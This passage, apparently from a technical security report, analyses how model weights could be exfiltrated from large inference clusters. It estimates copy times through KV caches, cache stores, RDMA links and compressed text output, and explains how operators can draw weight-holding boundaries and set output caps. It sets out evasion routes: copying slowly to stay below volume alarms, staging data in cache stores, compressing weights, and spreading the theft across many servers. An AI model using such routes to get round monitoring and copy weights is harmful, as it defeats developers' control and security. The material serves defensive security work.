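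| Deployment | Tokens per second per accelerator | Expert traffic per accelerator, at most |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, H800 | 1,850 | 18 GB/s |
| LMSYS, H100 | 2,790 | 28 GB/s |
| vLLM, H200 | 2,200 | 22 GB/s |
| SemiAnalysis, GB200 NVL72 | 7,070 | 71 GB/s |

The speeds aren't fully comparable, because SemiAnalysis may count input tokens as well as output tokens. This matters little for the traffic estimate, since the model routes each input token through as many experts as each output token.

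Each accelerator in the GB200 NVL72 can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, 18 times the speed of a 400 Gbps card. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 826 gigabytes per second on the system's successor, the GB300 NVL72. By DeepSeek's formula, 900 gigabytes per second would raise the theoretical ceiling from 67 to about 1,200 tokens per second.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* describes dividing the experts of DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3, among 64 of a rack's accelerators, which keeps the expert traffic inside the rack. NVIDIA measured up to 1.8 times as much output per accelerator with groups of 32 as with groups of eight. It states that expert parallelism on this scale would be impractical without the rack's 130 terabytes per second of total bandwidth. But DeepSeek's service ran even larger groups over InfiniBand.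 A reviewer should therefore expect expert traffic both inside racks and between them.

"Rack-scale" is also a loose term. Zhu and colleagues list systems that join 128 accelerators (AMD's Helios), 384 (Huawei's CloudMatrix384) and up to 9,216 (a pod of Google's TPU chips). The largest ones span many racks, so the fast links don't always stop at the edge of a rack.

Complete copies of a model, by contrast, exchange little data. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) studied bandwidth caps as a way to prove that a cluster is running inference and not training. They estimated that a 72-accelerator group serving DeepSeek-R1 needs to exchange only about 1.4 megabytes per second with the outside. In their experiments, traffic between two servers averaged about 10 kilobytes per second during inference, compared with about a gigabyte per second or more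 during training. They ran small models on four accelerators and did not consider KV caching, so the measurements are a poor guide to a large service that moves caches between groups. The estimate is more useful because it is based on the number of tokens such a group can process.

Each inference run began by loading the model, which exceeded the proposed cap of one megabyte per second. A cap meant to protect weights would have the same problem.

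### Weights that cross the fabric in normal operation

At one megabyte per second, loading the 805-gigabyte checkpoint of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take more than nine days. Operators need to load models much faster than that, and often. Zhu and colleagues list several occasions: starting a service, adding copies when demand rises, reloading a model unloaded to save capacity, and replacing a failed machine.

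Copying from a running server is faster than reading from disk. SGLang already has a function for this, but Zhu and colleagues found that it spent 10 to 110 seconds setting up connections before it moved any weights. Their FlashBoot system stores each accelerator's weights in one continuous block of memory. The server that already has the model publishes a 64-byte handle for each block, and a new server uses the handles to map that memory into its own address space, which takes about 10 milliseconds. The new server then copies the weights over NVLink. When eight copies start at once, each new server reads from the one before it, so no single link becomes a bottleneck. All eight received DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 0.3 seconds, counting only the data transfer and not the rest of the start-up.

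Weights also move while a service is running. Some experts receive far more tokens than others, so operators duplicate the busy ones. DeepSeek uses recent load figures to choose which experts to duplicate and updates the choice periodically, for example every ten minutes. An expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 entries per layer, which comes to 44 megabytes at one byte per entry, or 2.6 gigabytes over 58 layers. Each of the 32 accelerators in a prefill unit holds one duplicate. If DeepSeek replaced all 32 duplicates at once, the accelerators would load a total of 82 gigabytes, an eighth of the model's size. NVIDIA's software can also redistribute experts during service, and it schedules the weight updates between the model's computing steps to avoid pausing the service.

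The largest regular transfers occur in reinforcement learning. A model generates answers, a trainer scores them and adjusts the weights, and the inference servers load the new weights for the next round. Moonshot's open-source *checkpoint engine* updates the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 across thousands of accelerators in about 20 seconds. It normally broadcasts the weights to all servers at once, but has a peer-to-peer mode for servers that join later.

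Newer methods of sending weights are faster. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares ways to send Kimi K2's weights, which take up about a terabyte in 8-bit form. Sending them through disk takes several minutes, a standard broadcast takes about 50 seconds, and fabric-lib, a library from the AI search company Perplexity, takes about 1.2 seconds. Licker and colleagues, who developed fabric-lib, reached that speed by having 256 training accelerators each write their part of the weights directly into the memory of 128 inference accelerators. vLLM (2026) moved the larger 16-bit version from 32 training servers to 16 inference servers in 7.5 seconds.

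Weight transfers can happen during normal serving. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes a mode in which inference servers keep generating text while new weights arrive. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fast network connecting separate groups of accelerators for training and inference. The Laguna developers use the same inference software for reinforcement learning and for serving customers. A reviewer who finds that software on a customer-facing server should check whether its weight-update functions are enabled there and which machines can call them.

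Some services read weights from other machines to answer a request. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes this at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance splits the parameters of its recommendation models among dedicated servers, and the machines that rank content fetch the parameters they need over RDMA. These are not language models, but by the time of the paper they had run this way in production for more than two years.

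### Why volume is a poor alarm

If the defender set an alarm threshold above these routine transfers, a thief could stay below it by copying the weights slowly. Copying the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V3 over one hour requires 186 megabytes per second, about 0.1% of the expert traffic estimated above for one decode server.

The size of individual messages is a little more informative. Licker and colleagues give 256 kilobytes as typical for expert traffic, and at that size their library used only 116 of the 400 Gbps available. Weight updates use much larger messages, which fill the link. But a thief who controls a server can split the weights into small messages, so seeing only uniform small messages doesn't prove that no weights are moving. Expert traffic at that rate also leaves more than two-thirds of the link free to carry other data.

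Operators may be able to send full copies of the weights less often. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) describes sending only compressed changes to the weights after each training step, and cites another method that cuts this traffic about a hundredfold. At that rate, a terabyte update would shrink to around ten gigabytes, and a full copy over the same link would stand out more. Servers that start up or recover from a failure would still need the full weights.

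A defender can learn more from where the weights go. The scheduler records each new server, expert adjustment and training update, so security staff can check whether a transfer matches one of these events. This works only if the intruder cannot access the record and the defender has a complete list of the machines allowed to hold weights.

### What sharding protects

Dividing a model among machines, or *sharding* it, gives the defender some protection because no machine has to hold all of the weights. An intruder who could read only one server's memory would then get an incomplete model. In DeepSeek's 40-server decode unit, each accelerator holds one expert per layer, so a server has about 20 gigabytes of expert weights, 3% of the model, along with the attention layers. In the smaller prefill unit, each server has at least a quarter of the experts.

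This protection is shrinking as accelerators gain memory. Zhu and colleagues ran the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one server with just four accelerators, each holding 217 gigabytes of weights, so a thief would need only that server to steal the whole model.

Sharding a model across many servers does little to protect its weights if one server can read the memory of the others. A server with eight 400 Gbps network cards could collect the rest of DeepSeek-V3 in under two seconds. Ordinary expert traffic does not require that much access. In DeepSeek-V4, accelerators read activations directly from one another's memory, but the software can keep those activations in buffers that contain no weights.

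Fast loading requires access to the weights. In FlashBoot, the server that publishes the handles takes no part in the later reads, so its software may have no record of them. NVIDIA's memory-sharing service checks permissions per user, and all the participating servers run as the same user, so the permissions would probably not separate a compromised server from its peers. Stricter access rules on the fabric can narrow what each server reads, but they somewhat reduce speed or convenience.

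Sharding can weaken an output limit that applies to each server separately. If each of 40 servers had its own cap, a thief who controlled all of them could send a different piece of the weights out of each one, and copying the model would take a fortieth of the time it would take through a single server. Greenblatt's cap avoids this because it applies to the data center as a whole.

Local drives also need a check, because an operator may keep the full checkpoint on every server to speed up restarts. A server with 3% of the weights in its accelerators would then have all of them on disk.

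## Measuring the traffic to cache stores

KV caches and activations travel between machines that hold the same weights, so a boundary around those machines can contain both kinds of traffic. A *cache store* is memory or disks outside the accelerators where an operator keeps KV caches for reuse. It is harder to place relative to the boundary because it works without the weights.

### Why operators keep KV caches

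Later tokens don't affect earlier keys and values, so two prompts that begin with the same text have the same cache for that text. A prefill machine that loads a stored copy can skip computing it. Many requests begin with the same text as an earlier request. All users of an application may share one system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Chats repeat their earlier messages at each turn, and coding agents do so after every tool call.

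*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the coding records that Yoon and Yu used. The records come from 43 developers who worked with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In the median step, the model read about 119,000 tokens from a cache, received 875 new ones and wrote 214. Yoon and Yu's median context was shorter because they left out steps too long for Llama-3.1-70B. Caches supplied 95.7% of all prompt tokens. These figures are measurements based on the token counts that the two services reported.

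The services discarded idle caches, so some steps began to miss the cache after five idle minutes, and almost all did after an hour. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues modeled other retention times. Keeping each cache for one minute would supply 85.4% of tokens, and keeping it for an hour would supply 98.6%. But the longer period needs about seven times as much storage for idle sessions, and accelerator memory is too scarce to provide it.

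### From accelerator memory to networked flash

Serving software therefore moves caches through several tiers, each generally larger and slower than the last. Most of the examples below come from two papers. In *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference*, Ding, Nishant and colleagues (2026) tested servers for the chipmaker Marvell. *Mooncake*, by Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), describes Moonshot's system.

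| Tier | Example of capacity | Example of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 80 GB on an H100 | The accelerator reads it directly |
| Host memory | Up to 2 TB in a server with eight H200s | 165 GB/s to all eight together |
| Pooled memory on other machines | About 20 TB from 20 servers | 87 to 190 GB/s between servers |
| Local flash | 7 TB in an A100 server | A tenth to a fifteenth of the host memory link |
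| Networked flash | No limit by default in Mooncake's store | Depends on the storage network |

Ding and colleagues found that, for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, loading a cache from host memory was up to 100 times faster than recomputing it, and loading from disk was at most 9.7 times faster. For an 8-billion-parameter model with short prompts, loading from disk was slower than recomputing. A real service would gain less, because they repeated identical requests so that every lookup succeeded.

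A store saves time only if its link can deliver a cache faster than the accelerators could recompute it, so the KV rate is also a lower limit on the link's speed. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 8,192 stored tokens, Qin and colleagues calculated minimums of 6 and 19 gigabytes per second for servers with eight A800s (an older export model) and eight H800s, respectively. The calculation assumes that the accelerators run at their full theoretical speed. When the researchers varied network bandwidth in an experiment, users' waits rose sharply below 100 Gbps, which the researchers now recommend as the minimum. A defender therefore can't expect an operator to put a useful store behind a slow connection, and a 100 Gbps link could carry two terabytes of weights in 160 seconds.

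### How a store finds and moves a block

Mooncake's store divides a cache into blocks of 16 to 512 tokens. It names each block with a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the block's own tokens and on everything before them. In effect,

name(n) = hash(name(n−1), tokens in block n)

If two prompts contain a block with the same name, their text is therefore the same from the start through the end of that block. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the system, gives an example from real traffic. Two prompts of 6,955 and 6,472 tokens had the same first 12 block names. At 512 tokens per block, the second request could reuse 6,144 tokens and compute only the remaining 328.

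The paper from 2025 and Mooncake's documentation together describe the following sequence:

1. A scheduler computes the names for a new prompt and looks for the longest stored match. It chooses a prefill machine by weighing that match against the machine's queue.
2. The prefill machine asks a *master* server where the blocks are. The master sends their locations and protects them from deletion for five seconds.
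3. The prefill machine reads the blocks over RDMA, directly from the memory of the machines that hold them.
4. It computes the rest of the prompt, asks the master for space and writes the new blocks into the pool. Once it reports that they are complete, other machines can read them.
5. When the pool is 95% full, the master evicts about 5% of the stored objects, starting with those that nobody has used recently.

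The master handles names, sizes and locations, but the cached data never passes through it. A defender could learn from its records how much data a machine requested to store, but not what the machine wrote. The servers that contribute memory need neither accelerators nor weights, and an operator can run some of them only as storage.

*LMCache* (2025) describes an open-source layer that lets separate copies of a serving program save and share their caches. It can keep them in host memory or on disk, or pass them to another store. One such store is Mooncake, which LMCache can use over RDMA or TCP. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) mentions another, InfiniStore, which vLLM can reach through LMCache. A reviewer who finds LMCache in a service's configuration still has to find out which machines store the data.

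### How much data a store reads and writes

Reuse varies widely between services. In hour-long samples of Kimi's traffic, Qin and colleagues found that stored caches could supply about 40% of prompt tokens in ordinary conversations and 59% in requests from tools and agents, well below the 95.7% in the coding sessions. Reuse also varies between blocks. In the sample from the 2024 paper, more than half were never read again, while some were read tens of thousands of times.

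A terabyte of host memory holds only about three million cached tokens for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In most of the workloads, that was too little for even half of the possible reuse. When ten prefill servers shared their memory, the hit rate was up to 2.36 times the rate with separate caches, and prefill took up to 48% less computing time. Operators therefore have a good reason to connect every prefill machine to one pool.

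In the coding records, the models read 52.6 billion tokens from caches and processed 2.3 billion as new input. If each token took up 70,272 bytes, as in DeepSeek-V3, and all the caches had passed through a store, the 43 developers' sessions would have required 3.7 petabytes of reads and about 160 terabytes of writes. The models' entire output, including hidden reasoning, came to about 0.75 gigabytes of text. The token counts are measured, but the read and write volumes are only illustrative, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the cache sizes of these models and some caches were probably still in accelerator memory when the next step arrived.

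In this example, the store sends 22 times as much data to the weight-holding machines as it receives from them. A defender could use that imbalance, because only the writes can carry weights out. But the imbalance depends on the workload, and with 40% reuse, as in Kimi's conversations, prefill machines write more than they read. The writes are also large, because a prefill machine that saves everything it computes writes at its KV rate. Even at 2.6 Gbps, the lowest rate in Moonshot and Tsinghua's tests with 32K-token prompts, it would write two terabytes in less than two hours.

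Decode machines may write to the store as well. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.4 mostly reused the cache of its own previous answer, while Claude and GPT-5.5 mostly processed their previous answers again as new input. They suspect that GPT-5.4's decode machines write their caches back to the store, while those of the other two only read from it. They inferred this from users' logs, and the companies have not confirmed it.

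Loading from a store also adds traffic beyond what passes between prefill and decode. Yoon and Yu's estimate of the prefill-to-decode traffic assumes the prefill machine already holds the conversation's earlier cache. If the machine had to fetch a context of median length from a store, another 22 gigabytes would cross the network. Yoon and Yu used real context lengths and measured prefill times, but simulated the network. Their largest simulation had 256 accelerators, and its decode machines received caches but generated no text.

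The proposed network would make this traffic harder to measure. It replaces packet switches with an optical circuit switch, which steers light from one fiber to another and cannot inspect packets. The controller books a time window for each connection, so a defender could learn which machines were connected and for how long. That gives an upper limit on how much data they exchanged, but a 400 Gbps link can carry a lot of data in a short window.

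### Shared memory over CXL and dedicated hardware

Some newer designs avoid the network altogether. CXL (Compute Express Link) builds on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its expansion cards, and lets several servers share one pool of memory. Each server maps the pool into its own address space, so its accelerators can read it with the same instructions they use for host memory. *SAC* uses this to fetch only the cache entries that the model selects at each layer. The decode machine also writes the entries for new tokens back to the pool, so data flows in both directions until the answer is complete.

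*SAC*'s switch has a total bandwidth of 512 gigabytes per second and can connect up to eight servers. The researchers tested it on one server with eight accelerators. They describe a two-terabyte pool, although the two memory devices they list add up to 512 gigabytes. On average, throughput was 2.1 times as high as with RDMA, but the researchers emulated the RDMA pool by sending data out and back through the same server's network cards. Ding and colleagues cite a larger CXL system called Beluga, in which 16 servers share eight terabytes.

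Marvell's own design is a dedicated appliance with 32 terabytes of memory for 16 servers, each with a 128-gigabyte-per-second connection. A server could write two terabytes to it in 16 seconds. Marvell's results so far come from emulating the main chips and simulating the service, not from a working appliance. In the simulation, 300 long conversations overwhelmed a server with two terabytes of host memory, and its hit rate fell to 6%. With the appliance, the rate stayed at 82% and users waited less than a sixth as long for the first token. Ding and colleagues also claim that a server with the appliance could handle 64 times as many conversations, which is hard to reconcile with 16 times as much memory.

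CXL over copper cables reaches only a few meters, so the pool has to be in or near the same rack. Marvell's appliance uses optical fiber and could be much farther away. Either way, the transfers bypass both the RDMA fabric and the front-end network, so traffic counters on those networks would not record them. A reviewer has to look for memory links as well as network cables.

### Why stores matter for the boundary

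A cache store has to accept bulk writes from machines that hold the weights. Mooncake's write function takes a name and a sequence of bytes, which could be a piece of the weights as easily as a block of cache. Qin and colleagues describe Moonshot's pool as "petabyte-level", and one petabyte could hold 500 copies of a two-terabyte model. But the storage servers normally hold no weights, so a list of the machines that load the model would omit them.

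Stores also keep data after the request has ended. When Mooncake's store evicts a block, it only marks the block as deleted, and the bytes stay in memory until new data replaces them. Operators can keep blocks longer by adding disks. Under Mooncake's *SSD Offload Design*, the store saves blocks to a server's own flash drive when it would otherwise discard them. If the operator sets up a shared file system, the store also copies every new block there. By default, Mooncake sets no limit on the space these files use, and according to its documentation, the store cannot yet evict them.

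Because a cache store keeps data, it weakens a defense that relies on detecting sudden bursts of outgoing traffic. A thief could move data into the store at full speed, when large writes are normal, and take it out slowly much later, possibly without involving the serving machines.

For this to work, the thief needs another way to reach the store, and many stores have one. Storage traffic usually uses the front-end network and KV cache traffic usually uses the back-end fabric, so a store that spills from pooled memory to networked flash can be connected to both. Mooncake requires the same shared directory on every participating machine, and it allows several clusters to use one master. Any other system with access to that directory could also read the files. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes gateways that look up stored prefixes before routing a request, so machines near the internet can connect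 to the store's index, though not necessarily to its data.

Clusters can share less than this. In *Prefill-as-a-Service*, each cluster keeps its own pool of reusable caches, and a global manager tracks what every cluster has stored. Clusters send one another only the blocks needed for a current request and discard them after the transfer.

### What a stolen KV cache reveals

A KV cache contains no readable text, but it can reveal what users wrote. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) presents three ways to reconstruct a user's prompt from the cache. The attacker in that study is the company that runs the service, which has both the model's weights and the cache. An intruder who controls an inference server would also have both, but someone who stole only the store's disks would lack the weights unless the model is public.

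Scrambling the cache may not solve the problem. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) tests KV-Cloak, a published scheme that disguises caches with secret parameters and shuffles the entries within each block. In tests with 11 public models, the researchers recovered tokens from protected caches. They estimated the secret parameters once for each model and block size, then reused the estimates on other caches protected with the same secrets. Fresh shuffling for each cache did not prevent this.

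A block can also contain traces of text outside it, because its keys and values depend on all the text before it. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) put a family name in front of a passage and saved the cache for the passage alone. When the model later used that cache to answer questions about the passage, it sometimes produced the name, so *KV-Repurpose* now computes reusable caches from the document by itself. An operator who deletes only the blocks that contain a customer's details may therefore leave some of that information behind.

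These studies are about users' data, and their attackers either already have the weights or work with public models. A search found no research that recovers weights from KV caches. Recovery may still be possible, because the model uses its weights to compute every key and value, and a large store holds an enormous number of them.

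## Working out whether fast links defeat the output limit

The links that carry KV caches, activations and stored caches could each carry a full set of weights in seconds or minutes. Whether this defeats an output limit depends on what is at the other end of each link. MiniMax-M2.5 is a good worked example because its developer has published the weights, which has let outsiders measure how it runs.

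### Copy time for one model

Copy time follows from three numbers:

copy time = weight size / (compression factor × link rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller a thief can make the weights before sending them. It is 1 if the thief sends them uncompressed. The link rate is the cap on the link's speed or, if there is no cap, the link's maximum speed.

MiniMax-M2.5 has 229 billion parameters. vLLM's *MiniMax M2.5*, a deployment guide, describes the released weights as 8-bit, so at one byte per parameter they take up 229 gigabytes. One server with eight GPUs can hold them. SGLang's *MiniMax M2.5* gives one setup for eight GPUs, with eight-way tensor and expert parallelism, and another for four GPUs.

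For the text output, assume that each GPU generates 10,000 tokens per second and that each token takes two bytes. The server then has to send

8 GPUs × 10,000 tokens/s × 2 bytes = 160,000 bytes per second.

Suppose the operator caps text output at this rate, and a thief takes over all of it unnoticed. Copying the weights then takes 229 billion / 160,000 = 1.43 million seconds, or about 17 days.

Real servers generate far fewer than 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, so this assumption favors the thief. SemiAnalysis' benchmark site *InferenceX* lists about 13,100 tokens per second per chip on NVIDIA's newer B200, for prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. That figure appears to include the prompts, in which case only about 1,500 are output. The cloud company Lambda reports total and output tokens separately. In its test, two B200s processed 8,062 tokens per second but generated only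 896 of them, or 448 per GPU. At that speed, eight GPUs need to send 7.2 kilobytes per second, and the copy time is about a year. Lambda's test ran at most 32 requests at once, so a busier server, or one that only runs decode, would generate more.

Two bytes per token is close to the theoretical limit. A token can carry at most log₂(vocabulary size) bits, which is 16 bits for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and 17.6 bits for 200,000. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to calculate how much a thief could hide in text. But a server that sends ordinary English text needs a cap of about four bytes per token, which halves the copy time to eight days. The calculation also leaves out packet headers, images and audio, all of which would require a higher cap.

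The weights could cross a fast link in under a minute. At 32K-token prompts, the model produces KV cache at about 60 Gbps, and a link of that speed could carry the weights in 31 seconds. *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes a cluster whose servers each have 800 Gbps of RDMA bandwidth, enough to copy the weights in 2.3 seconds. (Those servers use H20s, a slower GPU made for export, while the KV rate comes from H200s.) A server with a 400 Gbps card for each of its eight GPUs could send the weights in 0.6 seconds.

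| What leaves | Rate | Copy time | With 8-fold compression | With 50-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 448 tokens/s per GPU | 7.2 KB/s | 370 days | 46 days | 7 days |
| Text, 10,000 tokens/s per GPU | 160 KB/s | 17 days | 2 days | 8 hours |
| KV cache stream | 60 Gbps | 31 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| RDMA connection | 800 Gbps | 2.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

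For an uncapped link, a reviewer should use the connection's speed rather than the KV rate, because a thief can use whatever capacity the service leaves idle. When Licker and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B on four H200s with 32K-token prompts, each prefill step took 13.3 milliseconds per layer and sending the resulting cache took 1.6 milliseconds, so the link was idle almost 90% of the time.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

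Operators already store weights in 8 or 4 bits, but they need formats that run fast. A thief can compress the weights further by accepting a much slower format and repairing the damage later with extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink 16-bit weights 16 to 100 times. MiniMax-M2.5 is already at 8 bits, so the equivalent reduction would be 8 to 50 times, the factors used in the table.

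The evidence is better for the low end of this range. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% before compression. They call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

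The larger Qwen2-7B lost more. At 1.5 bits per parameter its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, and even at 3 bits it was five points below the original. The model received only 50 million tokens of repair training, which may explain part of the loss.

The main evidence for the high end is Llama-3-70B, whose weights Brown and colleagues could reconstruct with little numerical error from 0.1 bits per parameter. They did not run full evaluations of the reconstructed model, so its abilities are unknown. Larger models seemed easier to compress in their tests, but none was as large as MiniMax-M2.5. A defender would probably be careless to plan for no compression, though planning for 50-fold compression is cautious.

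Compression divides every copy time by the same factor, but it matters most for the text output, because copying over the fast links was already too quick to stop. Without compression, copying through the text output takes seventeen days, which may be enough time to investigate an alarm and shut the service down. With compression it takes eight hours, so the staff on a single night shift would have to do both.

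Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft takes if the thief can use only part of the output. Their example is a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, behind a service that sends only text. They assumed that the thief controls 200,000 user accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Copying then takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from 0.2% to 83%. The 0.1% figure is a guess, and the calculation keeps it fixed even when the thief sends more.

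Images and audio require a much higher cap on output. If each user also receives an image and half an hour of audio per day, the 188 days shrink to less than five hours. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from the machines that assemble the final images or audio, and limiting transfers between them. The cap then has to allow only for the language model's own output.

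Changing the weights themselves regains little of the lost time. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, and it became only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also tested a defense similar to reshuffling the weights. They could undo it for a single layer with little computation, but recovering a whole model this way was much harder.

Compressing the text is more promising. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text is generally easier to compress than weights, and the small models in Redwood Research's experiment already compress it to less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, the eight GPUs in the example would need to send 10 kilobytes per second. Copying the weights at that rate would take 265 days without compressing them, and five days with 50-fold compression.

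### One server or a closed group

Capping each server's output doesn't work, because a busy prefill server for MiniMax-M2.5 has to send 7.5 gigabytes of KV cache per second. Under a cap of 160 kilobytes per second, sending one second's worth of cache would take 13 hours.

Now suppose the operator caps what leaves the prefill server and its decode server as a pair. The KV cache passes from one to the other without crossing the boundary. Only text has to leave the pair, so the cap can be 160 kilobytes per second and the copy time is 17 days again, even though the link between the two servers is as fast as before.

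The same reasoning applies to any set of machines:

copy time ≥ weight size / (compression factor × total rate of all links leaving the set)

Every byte that leaves the set has to cross at least one link with one end inside the set and the other outside. Links with both ends inside are not in the formula, so their speed does not affect the limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* applies this to a whole data center. If only 10 gigabytes leave it, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

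A narrow exit can therefore be enough for inference if the boundary surrounds a closed group of servers, with both ends of every fast link inside it, but not if it surrounds a single server.

A draft security standard is built around such a group. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, wants developers to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, calls the protected set of machines a "Weight Enclave". It requires hardware that limits the data leaving the enclave, but it does not apply this limit to each server inside. Systems that exchange large volumes of data can go inside the enclave, where traffic between them does not count toward the limit.

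According to the draft, this depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that must leave. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how low the limit should be. Their design is meant for models that a developer uses internally, on a network with no outside connections, so it avoids much of the traffic that a public service has to let out.

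### Gathering the weights inside the group

One objection is that a thief inside a closed group can still use the group's fast links. Someone who controls one server may be able to collect the rest of the weights from the other servers and send them out through the least protected exit.

The first part is realistic. When Licker and colleagues sent a trillion-parameter model between machines in 1.2 seconds, most of that time went on preparing the weights and waiting for other accelerators. At most 42 milliseconds of the transfer time did not overlap with other work.

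But the formula already accounts for this. It uses the size of the whole model, assumes sharding gives no protection, and adds up the output from every exit. Gathering the weights in one place does not let any more bytes cross the boundary.

Fast links between servers mean that the defender has to treat each exit as an exit for the whole model, even if the server next to it holds only a small share. Suppose the group's text output is capped at 160 kilobytes per second, but someone has forgotten a management port that runs at 1 Gbps. Copying the weights out through that port would take half an hour, or less than four minutes with 8-fold compression. A reviewer therefore has to count the connections for storage, monitoring and administration as well as the one that carries answers.

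### A wide link to an outside machine

A single uncapped 800 Gbps connection from the group to an outside machine cuts the time to copy MiniMax-M2.5 from 17 days to 2.3 seconds. The formula still holds, but the link greatly raises the total rate at which data can leave the group, so the objection is correct in this case. The defender has to remove the link, cap it or bring the other machine inside the boundary.

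The cap has to count outgoing bytes whichever side starts the transfer. With RDMA, an outside machine may be able to read memory inside the group, so a rule that only stops inside machines from opening connections would miss that transfer.

Operators sometimes build such links on purpose. Moonshot and Tsinghua's design sends KV caches between data centers over a connection of about 100 Gbps, which could transfer this model's weights in 18 seconds. If each data center had its own boundary, that connection would cross both boundaries.

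To catch thieves who hide model weights in a model's answers, Rinberg and colleagues propose recording every prompt and answer, then having a trusted server rerun a random sample with the same model and random seed. Honest runs of the model choose almost the same tokens each time, so a thief who changes many tokens to hide data gets caught. In tests on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, the best result left a thief less than 0.5% of the text's capacity to carry hidden data, which would make copying the weights at least 200 times slower. But the researchers assume that the server that passes answers to users is the only connection to the outside, so the check would not stop a thief who had a fast link to another machine.

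### Many narrow exits

The third objection is harder to answer than the first, because it can defeat the limit even when every exit has low bandwidth. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For MiniMax-M2.5, each server has to leak 23 megabytes, which takes 143 seconds if its text output is capped at 160 kilobytes per second. Rinberg and colleagues class this as fast exfiltration, meaning that it finishes before anyone can intervene.

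Drawing one boundary around all 10,000 servers does not solve the problem if they generate that much text. The total cap would have to be at least 1.6 gigabytes per second, and the copy time would still be 143 seconds. A combined cap helps only where the individual caps add up to more than the service needs, for example because each allows for a peak that the servers never all reach at once.

The formula also shows how many such servers a thief can control before the defender runs out of time:

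number of servers = weight size / (compression factor × cap per server × time the defender needs)

If the defender needs one day to respond and the thief can compress the weights 8-fold, the defender can allow at most two servers capped at 160 kilobytes per second each, or 46 at the 7.2 kilobytes per second based on Lambda's test. Larger models are easier to protect. A two-terabyte model would allow almost nine times as many servers at the same caps, and it would probably also generate fewer tokens per GPU.

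Greenblatt's strong guarantee can't be achieved for a model as small as MiniMax-M2.5. A single server could take 17 days at the generous rate, or about a year at Lambda's rate, to send out as many bytes of text as there are in the weights, so the cap can only give the defender time to notice a theft and stop it.

Checking the text lengthens that time. If Rinberg and colleagues' 200-fold slowdown also applied to this larger model, the thief with 10,000 servers would need eight hours instead of 143 seconds, or one hour with 8-fold compression. With the same slowdown, copying through a single server at the generous rate would take 66 days, even with 50-fold compression.

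A large service therefore has to make it unlikely that one intrusion reaches every server. The operator can divide the fleet into closed groups with separate administrators, keys and software updates, and give each group its own cap. A thief who controls only one group is then limited by that group's cap. But if all the groups take commands from the same scheduler or updates from the same system, someone who takes over either one may control every group, and the operator has to add the caps together again.

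## Choosing which machines belong inside the boundary

The boundary has to surround any machines that exchange data faster than the cap allows. To find them, a reviewer can start with the machines that hold weights on a diagram of the service, then add neighbors until every link leaving the group can run below the cap.

### Merging machines that need fast links

The cap comes from rearranging the copy-time formula. The defender decides how long a theft should take and how much compression to plan for:

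cap = weight size / (compression factor × time the defender needs)

The reviewer then works through five steps:

1. Draw every machine and every link between them, including memory links and management ports. Draw the links the scheduler could use, even if it rarely uses them.
2. For each link, write down the peak rate the service needs in each direction.
3. If a machine with weights needs to send data to another machine faster than the cap, merge the two.
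4. Treat the merged machines as one. Where several links now lead to the same neighbor, add up their rates, then repeat step 3.
5. Stop when no outgoing link needs more than the cap. Each merged group that holds weights is a weight-holding zone.

The reviewer's starting point doesn't matter, because merging can only increase the rate between two groups. The resulting zones are the smallest possible for that cap and design, though an operator can always draw larger ones.

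The reviewer still has to add up the traffic on all the outgoing links. A zone with ten links, each just below the cap, would let out almost ten times as much data as the defender planned for. The operator would then have to reduce the traffic, bring more machines inside the boundary, or accept that an attacker could copy the weights in less time.

Each link that crosses the boundary also needs an enforced limit, because it can usually carry far more than the service needs. NVIDIA lists ordinary TCP as the slowest way to connect prefill and decode machines, at one to three gigabytes per second. The 229 gigabytes of MiniMax-M2.5 could cross such a link in one to four minutes. Links that are fast only to bring in large amounts of data need a limit too, since most of them can send data out equally fast.

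### A small fleet

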